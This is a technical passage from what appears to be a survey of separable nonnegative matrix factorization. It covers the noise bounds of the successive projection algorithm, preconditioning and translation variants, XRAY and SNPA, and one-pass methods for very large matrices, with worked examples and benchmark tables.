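The bound uses β in place of ε, where β is the larger of two distances: the farthest any data point lies outside the true simplex, and the farthest any basis vector lies from its nearest pure column. A mixture deep inside the simplex can therefore be very noisy without affecting the bound, as long as the noise does not push it out.

A triangle with corners (20, 20, 10), (20, 30, 10) and (30, 22, 10) illustrates the gain. The seven data points are the corners, the midpoints of the sides and the centre, with noise of length 0.05 at the centre and 0.01 at the other points. The older formula gives an error of up to 2,151 and the new one up to 18.7. That is a large improvement, but the sides are only 10 to 13 long, so an estimate with an error of 18.7 would be further from the true corner than either of the other corners is. The noise is also too large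 for either theorem to apply.

Barbarino and Gillis use two basis vectors in the plane, w1 = (0, 1) and w2 = (0, 0), to demonstrate a more serious problem. The data are (0, 1), (ε, 1) and (0, 0), so the second column is a noisy copy of w1. SPA first picks (ε, 1), the longest column. Projecting it out leaves (0, 1) with a residual of length about ε and (0, 0) with none, so SPA picks (0, 1) next. It has chosen w1 twice and missed w2 by a distance of 1, however small ε is. Here K and σ_(r−1) are both 1 and β is ε, so the theorem of Jin and colleagues gives an error bound of 31ε, which is less than 1 when ε is small.

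Their proof relies on a lemma that is false in this example. According to the lemma, the distance between two points of the simplex is at least σ_(r−1) times the distance between their weight vectors. The weight vectors of w1 and w2, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, but w1 and w2 are only 1 apart, so the lemma would require √2 ≤ 1. The inequality holds with σ in place of σ_(r−1).

The same failure can occur when W has full rank, as Gillis and Vavasis require, although W in the example does not. Moving w2 to (0.001, 0) gives W full rank, with σ = 0.001 and σ_(r−1) = 1. Noise of length 0.002 in the copy of w1 still causes the failure, because after the first projection the residual of (0, 1) has length 0.002 and that of w2 only 0.001.

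Jin and colleagues are right that the position of a simplex does not make its corners harder to find in principle. But position does affect SPA, which measures every length from the origin and so cannot find a corner that lies there. The counterexample does not affect their other idea, that noise inside the simplex should not count.

### Applying the bound to data

To use the theorem, an analyst needs values for ε, K and σ. The noise level ε is easy to underestimate because it is the length of the noise in a whole column, and the worst column determines it, so a single damaged pixel can raise ε for the entire image. Suppose each of 200 spectral bands has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s. The noise then has length about 14s in a typical pixel and somewhat more in the worst of a million pixels. For the theorem to apply to ten materials with K = 1 and σ = 0.25, s would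 have to be below about 0.000002.

Impurity also counts as noise. If the purest pixel of some material contains a fraction η of other materials, it can be as far as 2ηK from that material's basis vector. In the first row of the table above, where the basis vectors are perpendicular, the guarantee therefore requires pixels that are roughly 99.9% pure, even if the instrument is perfect. For σ = 0.25, it can require more than 99.99%.

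W is unknown, but the picked columns give some information about its conditioning. Each is a weighted average of basis vectors, possibly scaled down, plus noise, so σ is at least σ_picked/√r − ε, where σ_picked is the smallest singular value of the matrix of picked columns. K is at most the length of the longest data column plus ε. With an estimate of ε, the analyst can check whether the noise condition holds, provided the data contain a pure column for each basis vector, an assumption the theorem gives no way to test.

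Most real data will fail the check, but this alone is no reason to reject the result, because the theorem covers only noise below the limit. Gillis and Vavasis call their bound "rather loose". In one of their tests, with 20 basis vectors and average values of 8.64 for K and 2.95 for σ, the formula permits noise of about 0.0005, but SPA found every pure column with noise up to about 0.77. A worst case like the three-vector example needs a mixture in exactly the wrong place and noise that pushes each column in exactly the wrong direction, and random noise rarely does this. The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes SPA fragile. Nearly dependent basis vectors reduce its tolerance to noise far more than a large number of basis vectors does, and the first pick is more reliable than the later ones.

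The squared dependence on conditioning comes from SPA, not from separable data. For the minimum-volume simplex, Barbarino and colleagues proved that, when the data are separable apart from noise, the error grows with 1/σ instead of 1/σ², and the permitted noise shrinks in proportion to σ instead of σ³. Their bounds also contain a factor of r√r and unspecified constants, and they hold for the exact solution of a nonconvex problem, which practical solvers may not find. Methods based on linear programming also avoid the square but are much slower. Preconditioning the data before running SPA requires less computation and reduces the error to a constant times (K/σ)ε.

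## Preconditioning and translating the data

SPA tolerates little noise when the basis vectors are nearly dependent, but a change of coordinates can make them less dependent without changing the weights H. If X = WH + N, then QX = (QW)H + QN for any matrix Q. A pure column stays pure, so an analyst can run SPA on QX and then look up the chosen columns in X. Preconditioning means choosing Q so that QW is better conditioned than W.

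If W is square, the ideal Q is W⁻¹, which turns the basis vectors into the columns of the identity matrix, which are perpendicular and equally long. The noise becomes W⁻¹N, whose columns can be as long as ε/σ, but the error bound still improves. In the proof for plain SPA, noise can shift at most 40Kε/σ² of a picked column's weight to the wrong basis vectors. In the new coordinates, K and σ are both 1 and the noise is at most ε/σ, so the misplaced weight is at most 40ε/σ. The weights are the same in both coordinate systems, so each picked column of X lies within (1 + 80K/σ)ε of its basis vector, and K/σ is no longer squared. The permitted noise becomes proportional to σ instead of σ³. For ten basis vectors with K = 1 and σ = 0.1, it rises about a hundredfold to 0.0002, and the error factor drops from 8,001 to 801.

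*Enhancing Pure-Pixel Identification Performance via Preconditioning* (Gillis and Ma, 2014) illustrates the gain from preconditioning with a small example. In one version, the basis vectors are (11, 10) and (10, 11), and the only mixture is their midpoint, (10.5, 10.5). The pure columns have length 14.87 and the midpoint has length 14.85. Suppose noise shortens both pure columns by a fraction δ and lengthens the midpoint by the same fraction. When δ is 0.0006 or more, the midpoint is the longest column, so SPA picks it. After multiplication by W⁻¹, the pure columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71. The midpoint then becomes the longest column only when δ reaches 0.17.

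W is unknown, so the preconditioners below estimate its inverse from the data. They only need to find the inverse up to a rotation, because rotations do not change lengths.

Most data also have more measurements than basis vectors, so W is not square. The usual first step is a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the r-dimensional subspace with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data columns. Each column's r coordinates in that subspace then replace its m measurements, which discards the noise outside the subspace. With ten materials, 200 spectral bands and equally strong Gaussian noise in every band, this removes about 95% of the squared noise and reduces the norm of the noise by a factor of about 4.5.

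### The smallest ellipsoid around the data

Gillis and Vavasis (2013), in *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, estimate W⁻¹ from the smallest ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains every data column. A positive definite matrix A describes such an ellipsoid as the set of points x with xᵀAx ≤ 1. Its volume is proportional to 1/√det(A), so the task is to

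maximise det(A) subject to xjᵀAxj ≤ 1 for every data column xj.

This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Without noise, its solution is A = (WWᵀ)⁻¹. The reason is easiest to see in coordinates where W is the identity. The data columns are then the weight vectors, whose entries are nonnegative and sum to at most one, so they all lie in the unit ball. Any ellipsoid xᵀCx ≤ 1 that contains the data must contain the r unit vectors, so the diagonal entries of C are at most 1 and its eigenvalues sum to at most r. The product of the eigenvalues, det(C), is then at most 1, so the ellipsoid is no smaller than the ball. In the original coordinates, the smallest ellipsoid is therefore the image of the unit ball under W. Factoring A as QᵀQ gives Q = W⁻¹ up to a rotation.

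Noise deforms the ellipsoid, but Gillis and Vavasis proved that if W is square and ε is at most σ/(8r√r), the largest singular value of QW is at most √40 (about 6.3) times the smallest, however badly conditioned W is. SPA on the transformed data therefore tolerates noise of order σ/(r√r), with an error of order (K/σ)ε. The dependence on σ cannot be improved, because noise of length σ can make the basis vectors linearly dependent.

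The program has about r²/2 unknowns and one constraint per data column, but at most r(r+1)/2 columns are needed to determine the ellipsoid. Gillis and Vavasis therefore start with columns that SPA selects, solve the program for those alone, add the columns that lie furthest outside the resulting ellipsoid, and repeat. This takes seconds on an image with 160,000 pixels and eight materials, but for larger r, a general-purpose solver on their laptop took about three minutes at r = 50 and ran out of memory at r = 100.

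An approximate ellipsoid is good enough. Gillis and Ma showed that if det(A) is a fraction α of its maximum, the error bound grows by a factor of α^(−3/2). At half the maximum, the bound grows by a factor of about 2.8 and, for r ≥ 3, the order of the permitted noise stays the same.

Mizutani (2013), in *Ellipsoidal Rounding for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Under Noisy Separability*, independently arrived at the same ellipsoid but used it to discard every column not on its boundary. Without noise, the columns that remain are all pure, because a weight vector has length 1 only if all its weight is on one basis vector. According to Gillis and Vavasis, the method may have to solve several semidefinite programs, and its guarantee requires that no basis vector has duplicates or near-duplicates in the data. That is a strong condition for images, where many pixels may show the same material.

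The guarantee of Gillis and Vavasis applies only when W is square. *Robustness Analysis of Preconditioned Successive Projection Algorithm* (Mizutani, 2018) extends it to data with more dimensions than basis vectors, for the full procedure of truncated SVD, ellipsoid and SPA. Let ‖N‖ be the largest singular value of the whole noise matrix, and let κ be the largest singular value of W divided by the smallest. κ is between K/σ and √r times K/σ. If ‖N‖ is at most σ/(1225√r), each pick lies within (432κ + 4)‖N‖ of its basis vector.

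This limit is looser by a factor of r than the one that follows directly from the square case. But ‖N‖ accumulates noise over all columns and can be as large as √n times ε. For independent Gaussian noise in 200 bands and a million pixels, it is around 70 times the length of the noise in a typical pixel. The theorem is therefore weakest for large data sets, even though more data doesn't necessarily make the task harder.

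### Whitening, and SPA as its own preconditioner

Whitening is a preconditioner that takes less computation and needs only the SVD. It divides each of the r coordinates by the corresponding singular value, so that the data are spread equally in every direction. This would yield W⁻¹ if the weights themselves were equally spread out. In general, without noise, the condition number of QW (its largest singular value divided by its smallest) equals that of H. Gillis and Ma showed that if the data columns are uniformly distributed over the simplex, this number is at most about √(1+r), or 3.3 for ten basis vectors. They also showed that the worst case is when one material fills every pixel except a single pure pixel for each of the others. The condition number is then √(n−r+1), about 1,000 for a million pixels, so whitening is risky when some basis vectors are rare.

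A third option is to run SPA twice. The first run picks r columns, the analyst multiplies the data by the inverse of the matrix of those columns (or its left inverse, if it is not square), and the second run picks r columns from the result. Barbarino and Gillis call this SPA². If the noise is low enough for the plain SPA theorem to apply, the first picks are close enough to W for their inverse to be a good preconditioner, and the final error is of order (K/σ)ε. The guarantee for SPA² does not allow more noise than the plain SPA theorem, because it relies on the first run being roughly right.

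In practice, SPA² can succeed even when the first run fails. In the example with basis vectors (11, 10) and (10, 11), set δ = 0.1. The first run picks the midpoint and then one of the pure columns, say the first. The preconditioner moves these two picks to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the missed pure column to about (1.64, −1). The missed column is now the longest, so the second run picks it first. It then picks the other pure column, which has length 0.85 after the projection, compared with 0.52 for the midpoint. This works because the preconditioner maps the smallest ellipsoid around the first run's picks to the unit ball, so any column outside that ellipsoid has a length above 1 in the new coordinates. If no column lies outside it, it is also the smallest ellipsoid around all the data.

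Gillis and Ma compared these methods on matrices with 20 basis vectors and the 190 midpoints between them. The noise pushed each midpoint away from the centre of the basis vectors by δ times its distance from that centre. Plain SPA recovered every pure column up to δ = 0.08, SPA² up to 0.39, and whitening and the ellipsoid both up to 0.45. Even preconditioning with the exact inverse of W would fail just above 0.45, when the midpoints become longer than the pure columns. Whitening did well because the midpoints are evenly spread. The ellipsoid runs took 3,508 seconds in total, compared with 34 for whitening and 31 for SPA².

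On a simulated image of the Hubble telescope with eight materials, blur and noise, plain SPA picked one material twice and missed another, while all three preconditioned versions found all eight. But Gillis and Ma saw no significant advantage from preconditioning in preliminary tests on real images, and they attribute this to outliers and high noise.

### Why the error still depends on the conditioning

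Barbarino and Gillis proved that the remaining factor K/σ in the error bounds is unavoidable for both the ellipsoid and SPA². Their examples have only two basis vectors, w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, δ), so the conditioning is 1/δ. For the ellipsoid, take δ = 0.1 and noise of length 0.01. The observed columns are

- a pure column of w1 at (1, 0), without noise;
- a pure column of w2 at (0, 0.09), which noise has shortened;
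- a mixture of 20% w1 and 80% w2 at (0.2, 0.09), which noise has pushed outwards.

The smallest ellipsoid around the two pure columns does not contain the mixture, since 0.2² + (0.09/0.09)² = 1.04. The ellipsoid around all three columns must therefore touch the mixture. After preconditioning, every column on the boundary has length 1, so SPA may pick the mixture instead of the pure column of w2. The error is then about 0.2. This is 20 times the noise, or twice the conditioning times ε. A slightly altered mixture has the same effect on SPA².

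Preconditioning makes the basis vectors equally long by stretching the second coordinate by a factor of about ten, which also stretches the noise in that coordinate. The example shows a limitation of these two methods only. A method that checked how well two columns reproduce the third could tell the candidates apart, because the mixture lies within 0.02 of the segment between the pure columns, while the pure column of w2 lies 0.2 from the segment between w1 and the mixture.

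### Translating instead of projecting

SPA measures length from the origin, so its accuracy depends on where the simplex lies. If the weights of every data column sum to exactly one, subtracting the same vector from all columns changes W but not H, so the analyst can move the origin. Translated SPA (T-SPA) picks the longest column as usual, but then subtracts it from all the others instead of projecting it out. This puts the first vertex at the origin, and later rounds proceed as in SPA.

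SPA can find only two corners of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). T-SPA finds all three, because subtracting the first corner moves the others to (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are linearly independent. In general, T-SPA can find one vertex more than the rank of W. This is enough for any simplex, but not for a neural network layer with many more features than dimensions.

Translation can also help when W has full rank. Barbarino and Gillis raise the triangle to a small height δ above the plane:

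```
W = [ -1  1  0 ]      after subtracting the first column:   [ 2  1 ]
    [ -1  0  1 ]                                            [ 1  2 ]
    [  δ  δ  δ ]                                            [ 0  0 ]
```

The smallest singular value of W is √3·δ, so its conditioning is of order 1/δ, about 82 for δ = 0.01. After the translation, the longest vector has length √5 and the smallest singular value is 1, so the conditioning is √5, or about 2.2, for every δ. Translating by a basis vector can also worsen the conditioning, but by at most a factor of two.

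Barbarino and Gillis proved that the first two picks of T-SPA, not just the first as with plain SPA, have an error of order (K/σ)ε, and that all three do when r = 3, if ε is below a constant times σ²/K. So when r = 3 and the noise is that small, T-SPA's error cannot grow with the square of the conditioning, as plain SPA's does in their three-vector example.

The disadvantage of translating the data is that the weights must sum to one. A black background pixel is harmless to SPA because it has length zero. After the translation, its length equals that of the longest original data column, so T-SPA may pick it as a vertex. Rescaling the columns beforehand restores the condition but amplifies the noise in dark pixels.

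### Replacing early picks

T-SPA comes from Fast Anchor Words, an algorithm that Arora, Ge, Halpern and colleagues published in 2013 for finding topics in text. The second part of Fast Anchor Words is a replacement pass that corrects early mistakes. For each of the r picks in turn, it projects the data onto the space perpendicular to the other r − 1 picks and replaces the current pick with the column whose projection is longest. This column gives the largest volume together with the other picks.

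The pass corrects SPA's mistake in the three-vector example of Barbarino and Gillis, where SPA picked w1, then a mixture of w2 and w3, then w3. With w1 and w3 projected out, the mixture has length 0.174 and the pure column of w2 has length 0.195, so the pass replaces the mixture with the pure column.

In Gillis and Vavasis's analysis, running this pass after plain SPA improves the error bound to order κε, but the permitted noise still shrinks roughly with σ³. The pass also takes about r times as much computation as SPA. In their simulated Hubble image, it corrected the estimate of one material and worsened that of another, leaving the average error unchanged. When noise is high, picks that span a larger volume are not necessarily closer to the basis vectors.

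### Translation with lifting

Barbarino and Gillis also propose translated and lifted SPA (TL-SPA). Before the first pick, it moves the origin to the middle of the data by subtracting the average data column from every column, then appends the same constant c to each column as an extra coordinate. The extra coordinate is necessary because vectors whose average is zero are linearly dependent, so SPA could not find all of them. Lifting puts the simplex at height c above the origin, which makes its vertices linearly independent again.

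If the subtracted vector is the average of the basis vectors, lifting replaces the zero singular value of the centred W with c√r and leaves the others unchanged. The best c puts c√r between the smallest and largest of the others. For the triangle above, the centred W has nonzero singular values 1 and √3, and c = 0.6 adds a third of about 1.04. The longest lifted vector has length 1.54, so the conditioning is about 1.5, compared with 2.2 for T-SPA.

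W is unknown, so TL-SPA estimates c from the distances between the data columns and their average. In the tests, multiplying c by anything from 0.1 to 2 had a modest effect on the conditioning, but multiplying it by 10 made the conditioning clearly worse. The choice of centre is harder to justify, because the average data column is near the average basis vector only if the data are evenly spread. TL-SPA has no robustness guarantee yet.

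### Tests on synthetic data

Barbarino and Gillis compared six variants in four settings, each with ten basis vectors. In the first two, the data contain the pure columns and 100 random mixtures, with Gaussian noise added to every column. The basis is well conditioned in the first setting, while in the second its largest singular value is a million times its smallest. The third and fourth settings push the 45 midpoints between basis vectors outwards, as in the test by Gillis and Ma. In the fourth, the data have only nine coordinates, so W cannot have full column rank.

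The experiments used 51 noise levels per setting, with 30 matrices generated at each. The table gives the highest level at which a method found every pure column in all 30 matrices. In the Gaussian settings, the level is the size of N relative to WH. In the midpoint settings, it is the fraction δ by which each midpoint moves outwards. TL-SPA² is SPA² applied to translated and lifted data.

| Method | Well conditioned, Gaussian noise | Badly conditioned, Gaussian noise | Midpoints pushed outwards | Midpoints, nine coordinates |
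|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 0.136 | 0.000005 | 0.182 | 0 |
| T-SPA | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.174 | 0.017 |
| Fast Anchor Words | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.263 | 0.100 |
| TL-SPA | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| SPA² | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.380 | 0 |
| TL-SPA² | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.417 | 0.302 |

In the first setting, the condition number of W is already below 4, and reducing it makes no difference. In the second, SPA² reduces the condition number from about 500,000 to nearly 1 at the lowest noise levels, but tolerates only four times as much noise as SPA. At the highest noise level SPA² tolerates, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.000001, the same as the smallest singular value of W, and a change of coordinates stretches both equally.

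The variants differ most when the noise is adversarial. Translation alone does not help with the midpoints in the third setting, but preconditioning more than doubles the noise tolerance. TL-SPA² reaches 0.417 here and the exact inverse of W would reach 0.5, so better preconditioning could add little. In the fourth setting, SPA and SPA² fail even without noise because they cannot return more than nine columns. TL-SPA² tolerates three times as much noise there as Fast Anchor Words, the next best method, and takes only about twice as long as SPA.

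## Extreme-ray methods and very large matrices

SPA can return no more columns than the rank of W, because its projections also remove combinations with negative weights. XRAY and the successive nonnegative projection algorithm (SNPA) subtract only nonnegative combinations, so both can find more basis vectors than the data have dimensions. However, they must solve a small least-squares problem for each data column in every round.

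### XRAY step by step

*Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur, 2013) introduced XRAY, which is designed for nonnegative data and finds the extreme rays of the data cone one at a time.

```
Input:   data X (m by n), number r of columns to pick
R = X,   K = empty list
repeat r times:
    i = index of a column whose residual R(:,i) is not zero
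    j = index with the largest value of R(:,i)ᵀ X(:,j) / (sum of X(:,j))
    append j to K
    H = nonnegative weights that best fit X by the columns in K
    R = X - X(:,K) H
```

XRAY takes a column i that lies outside the cone of the columns chosen so far and uses it only to set a direction. It then adds the column j that lies furthest in that direction after scaling, so j will be pure even if i is a mixture.

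The second round of the running example shows this. XRAY has already picked w1, and i is the centre, a mixture of all three basis vectors. The centre's residual is (0, 4/3, 2/3).

| Data column | Residual after fitting with w1 | Score in the direction of the centre's residual |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| w2 | (0, 3, 0) | 1 |
| w3 | (0, 1, 2) | 0.67 |
| Midpoint of w1 and w2 | (0, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
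| Centre | (0, 4/3, 2/3) | 0.56 |

XRAY adds w2, but it would have added w3 if i had been w3. Brightness does not affect the scores, because each score is divided by its column's sum. The sunlit mixed pixel (5, 3, 0), which SPA would pick first, scores 0.5, the same as the unlit midpoint.

XRAY can also find the fourth basis vector that SPA missed, w4 = (3, 0, 1). Once XRAY has selected w1, w2 and w3, the best nonnegative fit to w4 is 0.65w1 + 0.4w3, which leaves a residual of (0, −0.4, 0.2). Only column w4 has a positive score along this residual, so XRAY adds it in the fourth round.

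### Why the added column is an extreme ray

Let u be the residual of column i. Every column already in the list has an inner product of at most zero with u, since otherwise increasing its weight would improve the fit. If its weight is positive, the inner product is exactly zero, since otherwise reducing the weight would improve the fit. The fitted part of column i is therefore perpendicular to u, so the inner product of u with column i is ‖u‖², which is positive. The plane perpendicular to u thus separates column i from the current cone.

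If every column is scaled to sum to one and there is no noise, each data column is a weighted average of the scaled basis vectors, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores. A mixture therefore can't score higher than the highest-scoring basis vector in it. If a single column has the highest score, it must be pure. It is also new, because its score is positive and the columns already in the list score zero or less. This argument does not require the basis vectors to be linearly independent.

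Ties are more troublesome in XRAY than in SPA, because a linear score, unlike squared length, can be equal along a whole edge. Suppose the basis vectors are the three unit vectors, and in the first round i is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0). Then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and the midpoint all score 0.5. Kumar and colleagues recommend adding both columns if exactly two tie, since both are then extreme rays, and running XRAY on the tied columns alone if more than two tie. This remedy does not work with noisy data, because noise turns an exact tie into a near-tie in which the midpoint may score highest.

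### Selection variants

Without noise, any column outside the cone can serve as i, but with noise the choice matters. Kumar and colleagues tested three rules: a random column, the column with the longest residual ("max"), and the column whose residual has the largest inner products with the data as a whole ("dist"). On matrices with 20 basis vectors, 190 random mixtures and Gaussian noise, "max" recovered the most pure columns, followed by "dist" and SPA, while the random rule did much worse.

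A fourth variant, "greedy", does not use i and adds the column that most reduces the total squared error by itself. It can fail even on exactly separable data. In the running example, it first picks the midpoint, which lowers the squared error from 46.7 to 13.0. The best pure column, w1, would lower it only to 18.5. Kumar and colleagues still found the variant useful on noisy text, because it takes all the residuals into account.

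In their text experiments, the columns were words and the chosen columns were anchor words. They trained a classifier on 5% of the documents, using only 100 anchor words as features. With the greedy variant of XRAY, first rescaling each column to sum to one lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 31.7% on a collection of news stories, and from 87.8% to 75.4% and 83.0% to 55.7% on two other collections. The original weights emphasize informative words, and rescaling removes that emphasis. SPA needs the rescaling for such data and XRAY does not, which is a practical reason to prefer XRAY for text.

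In an earlier version of the paper (Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur, 2012), XRAY's word list for the Lewinsky scandal starts with "lewinsky" and "monica", and SPA's starts with "acknowledging" and "constitute".

XRAY has no proven noise bound. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and the 2012 version lists a formal noise analysis as future work. A later extension by Kumar and Sindhwani (2013), *Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization with ℓ1- and Bregman Loss Functions*, also lacks a noise bound, and its proof of correctness covers only exactly separable data. The extension fits the data by least absolute error, so a few badly corrupted entries have less influence, and uses the signs of the residual's entries as the direction. Kumar and Sindhwani applied it to video, where a few pixels act as anchors for the background and moving objects count as sparse noise. It separated the background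 from the moving objects as well as robust principal component analysis, then the leading method, and trained about ten times faster.

### SNPA

Gillis developed SNPA partly to obtain the noise analysis that XRAY lacks. Like SPA, it picks the column with the longest residual. For each original data column, it then finds the nearest point in the convex hull of the chosen columns and the origin, which means that the weights on the chosen columns must be nonnegative and sum to at most one. The new residual is the data column minus this point.

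On the example with four basis vectors, SNPA picks w1, w2 and w3, just as SPA does. The point in the hull nearest to w4 lies on the segment between w1 and w3, at a distance of 0.46, and all other residuals are zero, so SNPA picks w4 next. The number of vertices is no longer limited by the dimension, since even in the plane a polygon can have any number of corners, each outside the hull of the others.

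SNPA can still fail when two residuals coincide. Suppose the basis vectors are (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). SNPA picks (4, 0) first, and projecting the other two onto the segment from the origin to (4, 0) leaves both with the residual (0, 1). Every mixture of those two also has this residual, so the slightest noise can make SNPA pick a mixture instead of a basis vector.

The noise bound therefore depends on a number β, the smaller of two quantities:

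- the shortest residual of any basis vector after projection onto the hull of all the others and the origin;
- 1/√2 times the smallest distance between the residuals of two basis vectors after projection onto the hull of the origin and any selection of the others.

With K as the length of the longest basis vector, Gillis's theorem for squared length requires

ε < β² / (128KC), where C = 1 + 144K²/β²,

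and guarantees that each pick lies within Cε of a different basis vector. (Gillis also states the result in a looser form, with the cube of K/β in the error.) For K = 1 and β = 0.5, the permitted noise is about 0.000003 and the error factor is 577. SPA's theorem permits about a hundred times more noise when σ is 0.5 and there are ten basis vectors. But β is never smaller than σ, and it can be positive when σ is zero and SPA has no guarantee at all. If W has full rank, SNPA also has a bound in terms of σ, of the same order as SPA's.

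Gillis compared SPA, SNPA and the "max" variant of XRAY on matrices with 20 basis vectors. In half of the tests the data had only ten dimensions, and in the other half W was ill-conditioned. The mixtures were either random, with Gaussian noise, or midpoints that the noise pushed outwards. The table gives the highest noise parameter at which each method found every basis vector in all 25 matrices. The scale of this parameter differs between the two kinds of mixture.

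| Data | SPA | SNPA | XRAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dimensions, random mixtures | 0 | 0.017 | 0.0076 |
| Ten dimensions, midpoints | 0 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Badly conditioned, random mixtures | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Badly conditioned, midpoints | 0.00011 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |

XRAY does worst on the midpoints, where near-ties are common. The last row exaggerates the difference, though. If finding 95% of the basis vectors counts as success, all three methods reach between 0.07 and 0.09.

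The total number of operations is of order mnr, as for SPA, but the constant is much larger. On these small matrices, SNPA took eight or nine seconds, XRAY about one second and SPA less than a hundredth of a second. On an aerial image of a town with 162 bands and 94,249 pixels, picking eight columns took SNPA about a minute, XRAY half a minute and SPA less than half a second. The reconstruction error was 5.6% for SNPA, 6.8% for XRAY and 9.5% for SPA, and only SNPA distinguished grass from trees.

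XRAY and SNPA both avoid the rank limit that rules out SPA for superposition, but each assumes a condition that neural activations may violate. XRAY needs a vector whose inner product with every data column is positive. The vector of ones works for nonnegative data, but if the feature directions surround the origin, no such vector exists and the cone may have no extreme rays. SNPA accepts data with negative entries but requires the weights in each column to sum to at most one, and an activation with many strongly active features would violate this requirement.

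### Parallel XRAY

XRAY is easy to parallelize because each column's score and nonnegative fit can be computed separately. Kumar and colleagues also avoid storing the residuals by computing the n by n matrix XᵀX once and deriving all later scores from it, skipping zero entries. With eight cores and r = 100, the greedy variant had the following running times.

| Data | Size | Nonzero entries in XᵀX | Time | Memory |
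|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter messages | 124,708 by 25,998 | 0.2% | 9.8 s | 1 GB |
| Reuters news | 781,265 by 43,001 | 5% | 409 s | 3.6 GB |
| People and places on web pages | 351,849 by 44,739 | 99.8% | 1,147 s | 30.2 GB |

Hottopixx, a method based on linear programming, took 328, 1,884 and 1,893 seconds to make five passes over the same three data sets. On the first two, XRAY ran 4.2 to 4.5 times faster with eight threads than with one. The XRAY times are for the variant that has no guarantee even without noise, but the other variants require similar amounts of computation.

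The number of columns is the limiting factor. For an image with a million pixels, XᵀX would have a trillion entries, few of them zero.

### One pass over a tall matrix

If a matrix has billions of rows but few columns, reading it from disk takes longer than picking the columns. Benson, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable methods for nonnegative matrix factorizations of near-separable tall-and-skinny matrices*, reduce such a matrix to a small one in a single pass. They use the QR factorization X = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R is an n by n triangular matrix (not the residual, as before). Since XᵀX = RᵀR, the columns of R have the same lengths and inner products as those of X. SPA and greedy XRAY therefore pick the same columns from R as from X. The weights H and the reconstruction error are also the same, so an analyst can try many values of r without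 reading the data again.

The program never needs Q. It splits the rows into blocks, computes a small triangular factor for each block, stacks these factors and factors the stack to get R. Different machines can process different blocks. This transformation changes the column sums, but the program can compute the original sums during the same pass and use them to rescale the columns of R afterwards. It can also add new rows by placing them under the current R and factoring again, which makes the method suitable for a stream of measurements. A new data point is harder to add, because it is a new column and its inner products with the old columns require the original data.

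The reduction is exact apart from rounding, so SPA's noise theorem applies to the result unchanged. Greedy XRAY gains no guarantee from it.

Benson and colleagues tested the method on a cluster of ten machines with 40 cores. They report the chosen columns and the errors, but no running times.

- A synthetic matrix with 200 million rows, 200 columns and 20 basis vectors took up 286 GB. SPA found all 20 pure columns, both without noise and with small noise. Greedy XRAY needed 21 picks to find them.
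- Simulations of heat flow in a steel block gave 4.9 billion rows and 64 columns, more than 2 TB. Each column stood for a different radius of a foam bubble in the block. With r = 10, SPA and XRAY chose different columns, but in both results every remaining column was a combination of the two chosen columns on either side of it.
- Pairs of measurements on 40,000 blood cells gave 1.6 billion rows and 25 columns, or 345 GB. SPA's error stayed large until it had picked 22 of the 25 columns, so a small separable model does not describe these data well.

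The method requires an n by n matrix to fit in memory. Benson and colleagues estimate that this limits n, the number of columns, to about 30,000 on a machine with somewhat more than 8 GB. This rules out most images and collections of neural activations, where each pixel or token is a column. Transposing the matrix would make it tall, but the algorithm would then look for pure rows instead of pure columns.

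### Random projections

Another one-pass method projects the data onto k random directions and keeps the columns at the two ends of each projection. It is a small version of the 1995 procedure of Boardman, Kruse and Green. According to Benson and colleagues, Damle and Sun proved that for separable data, on the order of r log r projections are enough to find every pure column with high probability. The logarithm is plausible because the column at each end of a projection is a vertex, and if all r vertices are equally likely, it takes about r log r draws to see each one at least once. A vertex that barely protrudes from the others is seldom at an end, so finding it may take many more projections.

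In the conference version of the paper, Benson and colleagues say the result also covers nearly separable data, but they give no limit on the noise. On the 286 GB matrix, random projection found all 20 pure columns. The projection does not preserve the information needed to compute H, so their program also computes R during the same pass.

With noise, mixtures can also appear at the ends. Divide-and-conquer anchoring, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2013, deals with this by counting how often each column is at an end and keeping the r most frequent. *Quantum Divide-and-Conquer Anchoring for Separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) proposes a version of the method for quantum computers.

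For matrices with many rows and columns, Tepper and Sapiro (2015) adapt the random directions to the data in *Compressed Nonnegative Matrix Factorization is Fast and Accurate*. They multiply X by a random matrix with r + 10 columns, compute perpendicular unit vectors that span the result, and replace each data column's m measurements with its coordinates along these vectors. SPA or XRAY then runs on a matrix with r + 10 rows. This takes two passes over the data, one to find the vectors and one to compute the coordinates.

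Tepper and Sapiro used this method with SPA to pick 130 representative frames from an 11-minute film with 15,691 frames, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The low-resolution version (43.6 GB) took 32 minutes, with a relative error of 0.29, and the high-resolution version (391 GB) took 5 hours 46 minutes, with an error of 0.27. On a five-second clip, compression was also more accurate than the QR method. With six frames, its error was 0.42 instead of 0.54, and it took 2.3 seconds instead of 18.8. Tepper and Sapiro suggest that compression removes some of the variation that a few frames can't explain.

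For r = 20, the cited theory bounds the expected compression error over the whole matrix at 1.8 times the smallest error possible with any 20-dimensional subspace. This bound does not determine which columns SPA will pick. SPA's theorem could be applied by treating the compression error as additional noise, but the bound covers all columns together, and for a million columns it can be over a thousand times the noise in one column. The effect of compression seems small in practice. On noiseless synthetic matrices, SPA and XRAY picked the same columns with and without it.

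Convex formulations of separable NMF are harder to scale because they usually have a variable for every pair of data columns. Pan and colleagues proposed gradient-based first-order methods to make their 2025 model practical for larger data.

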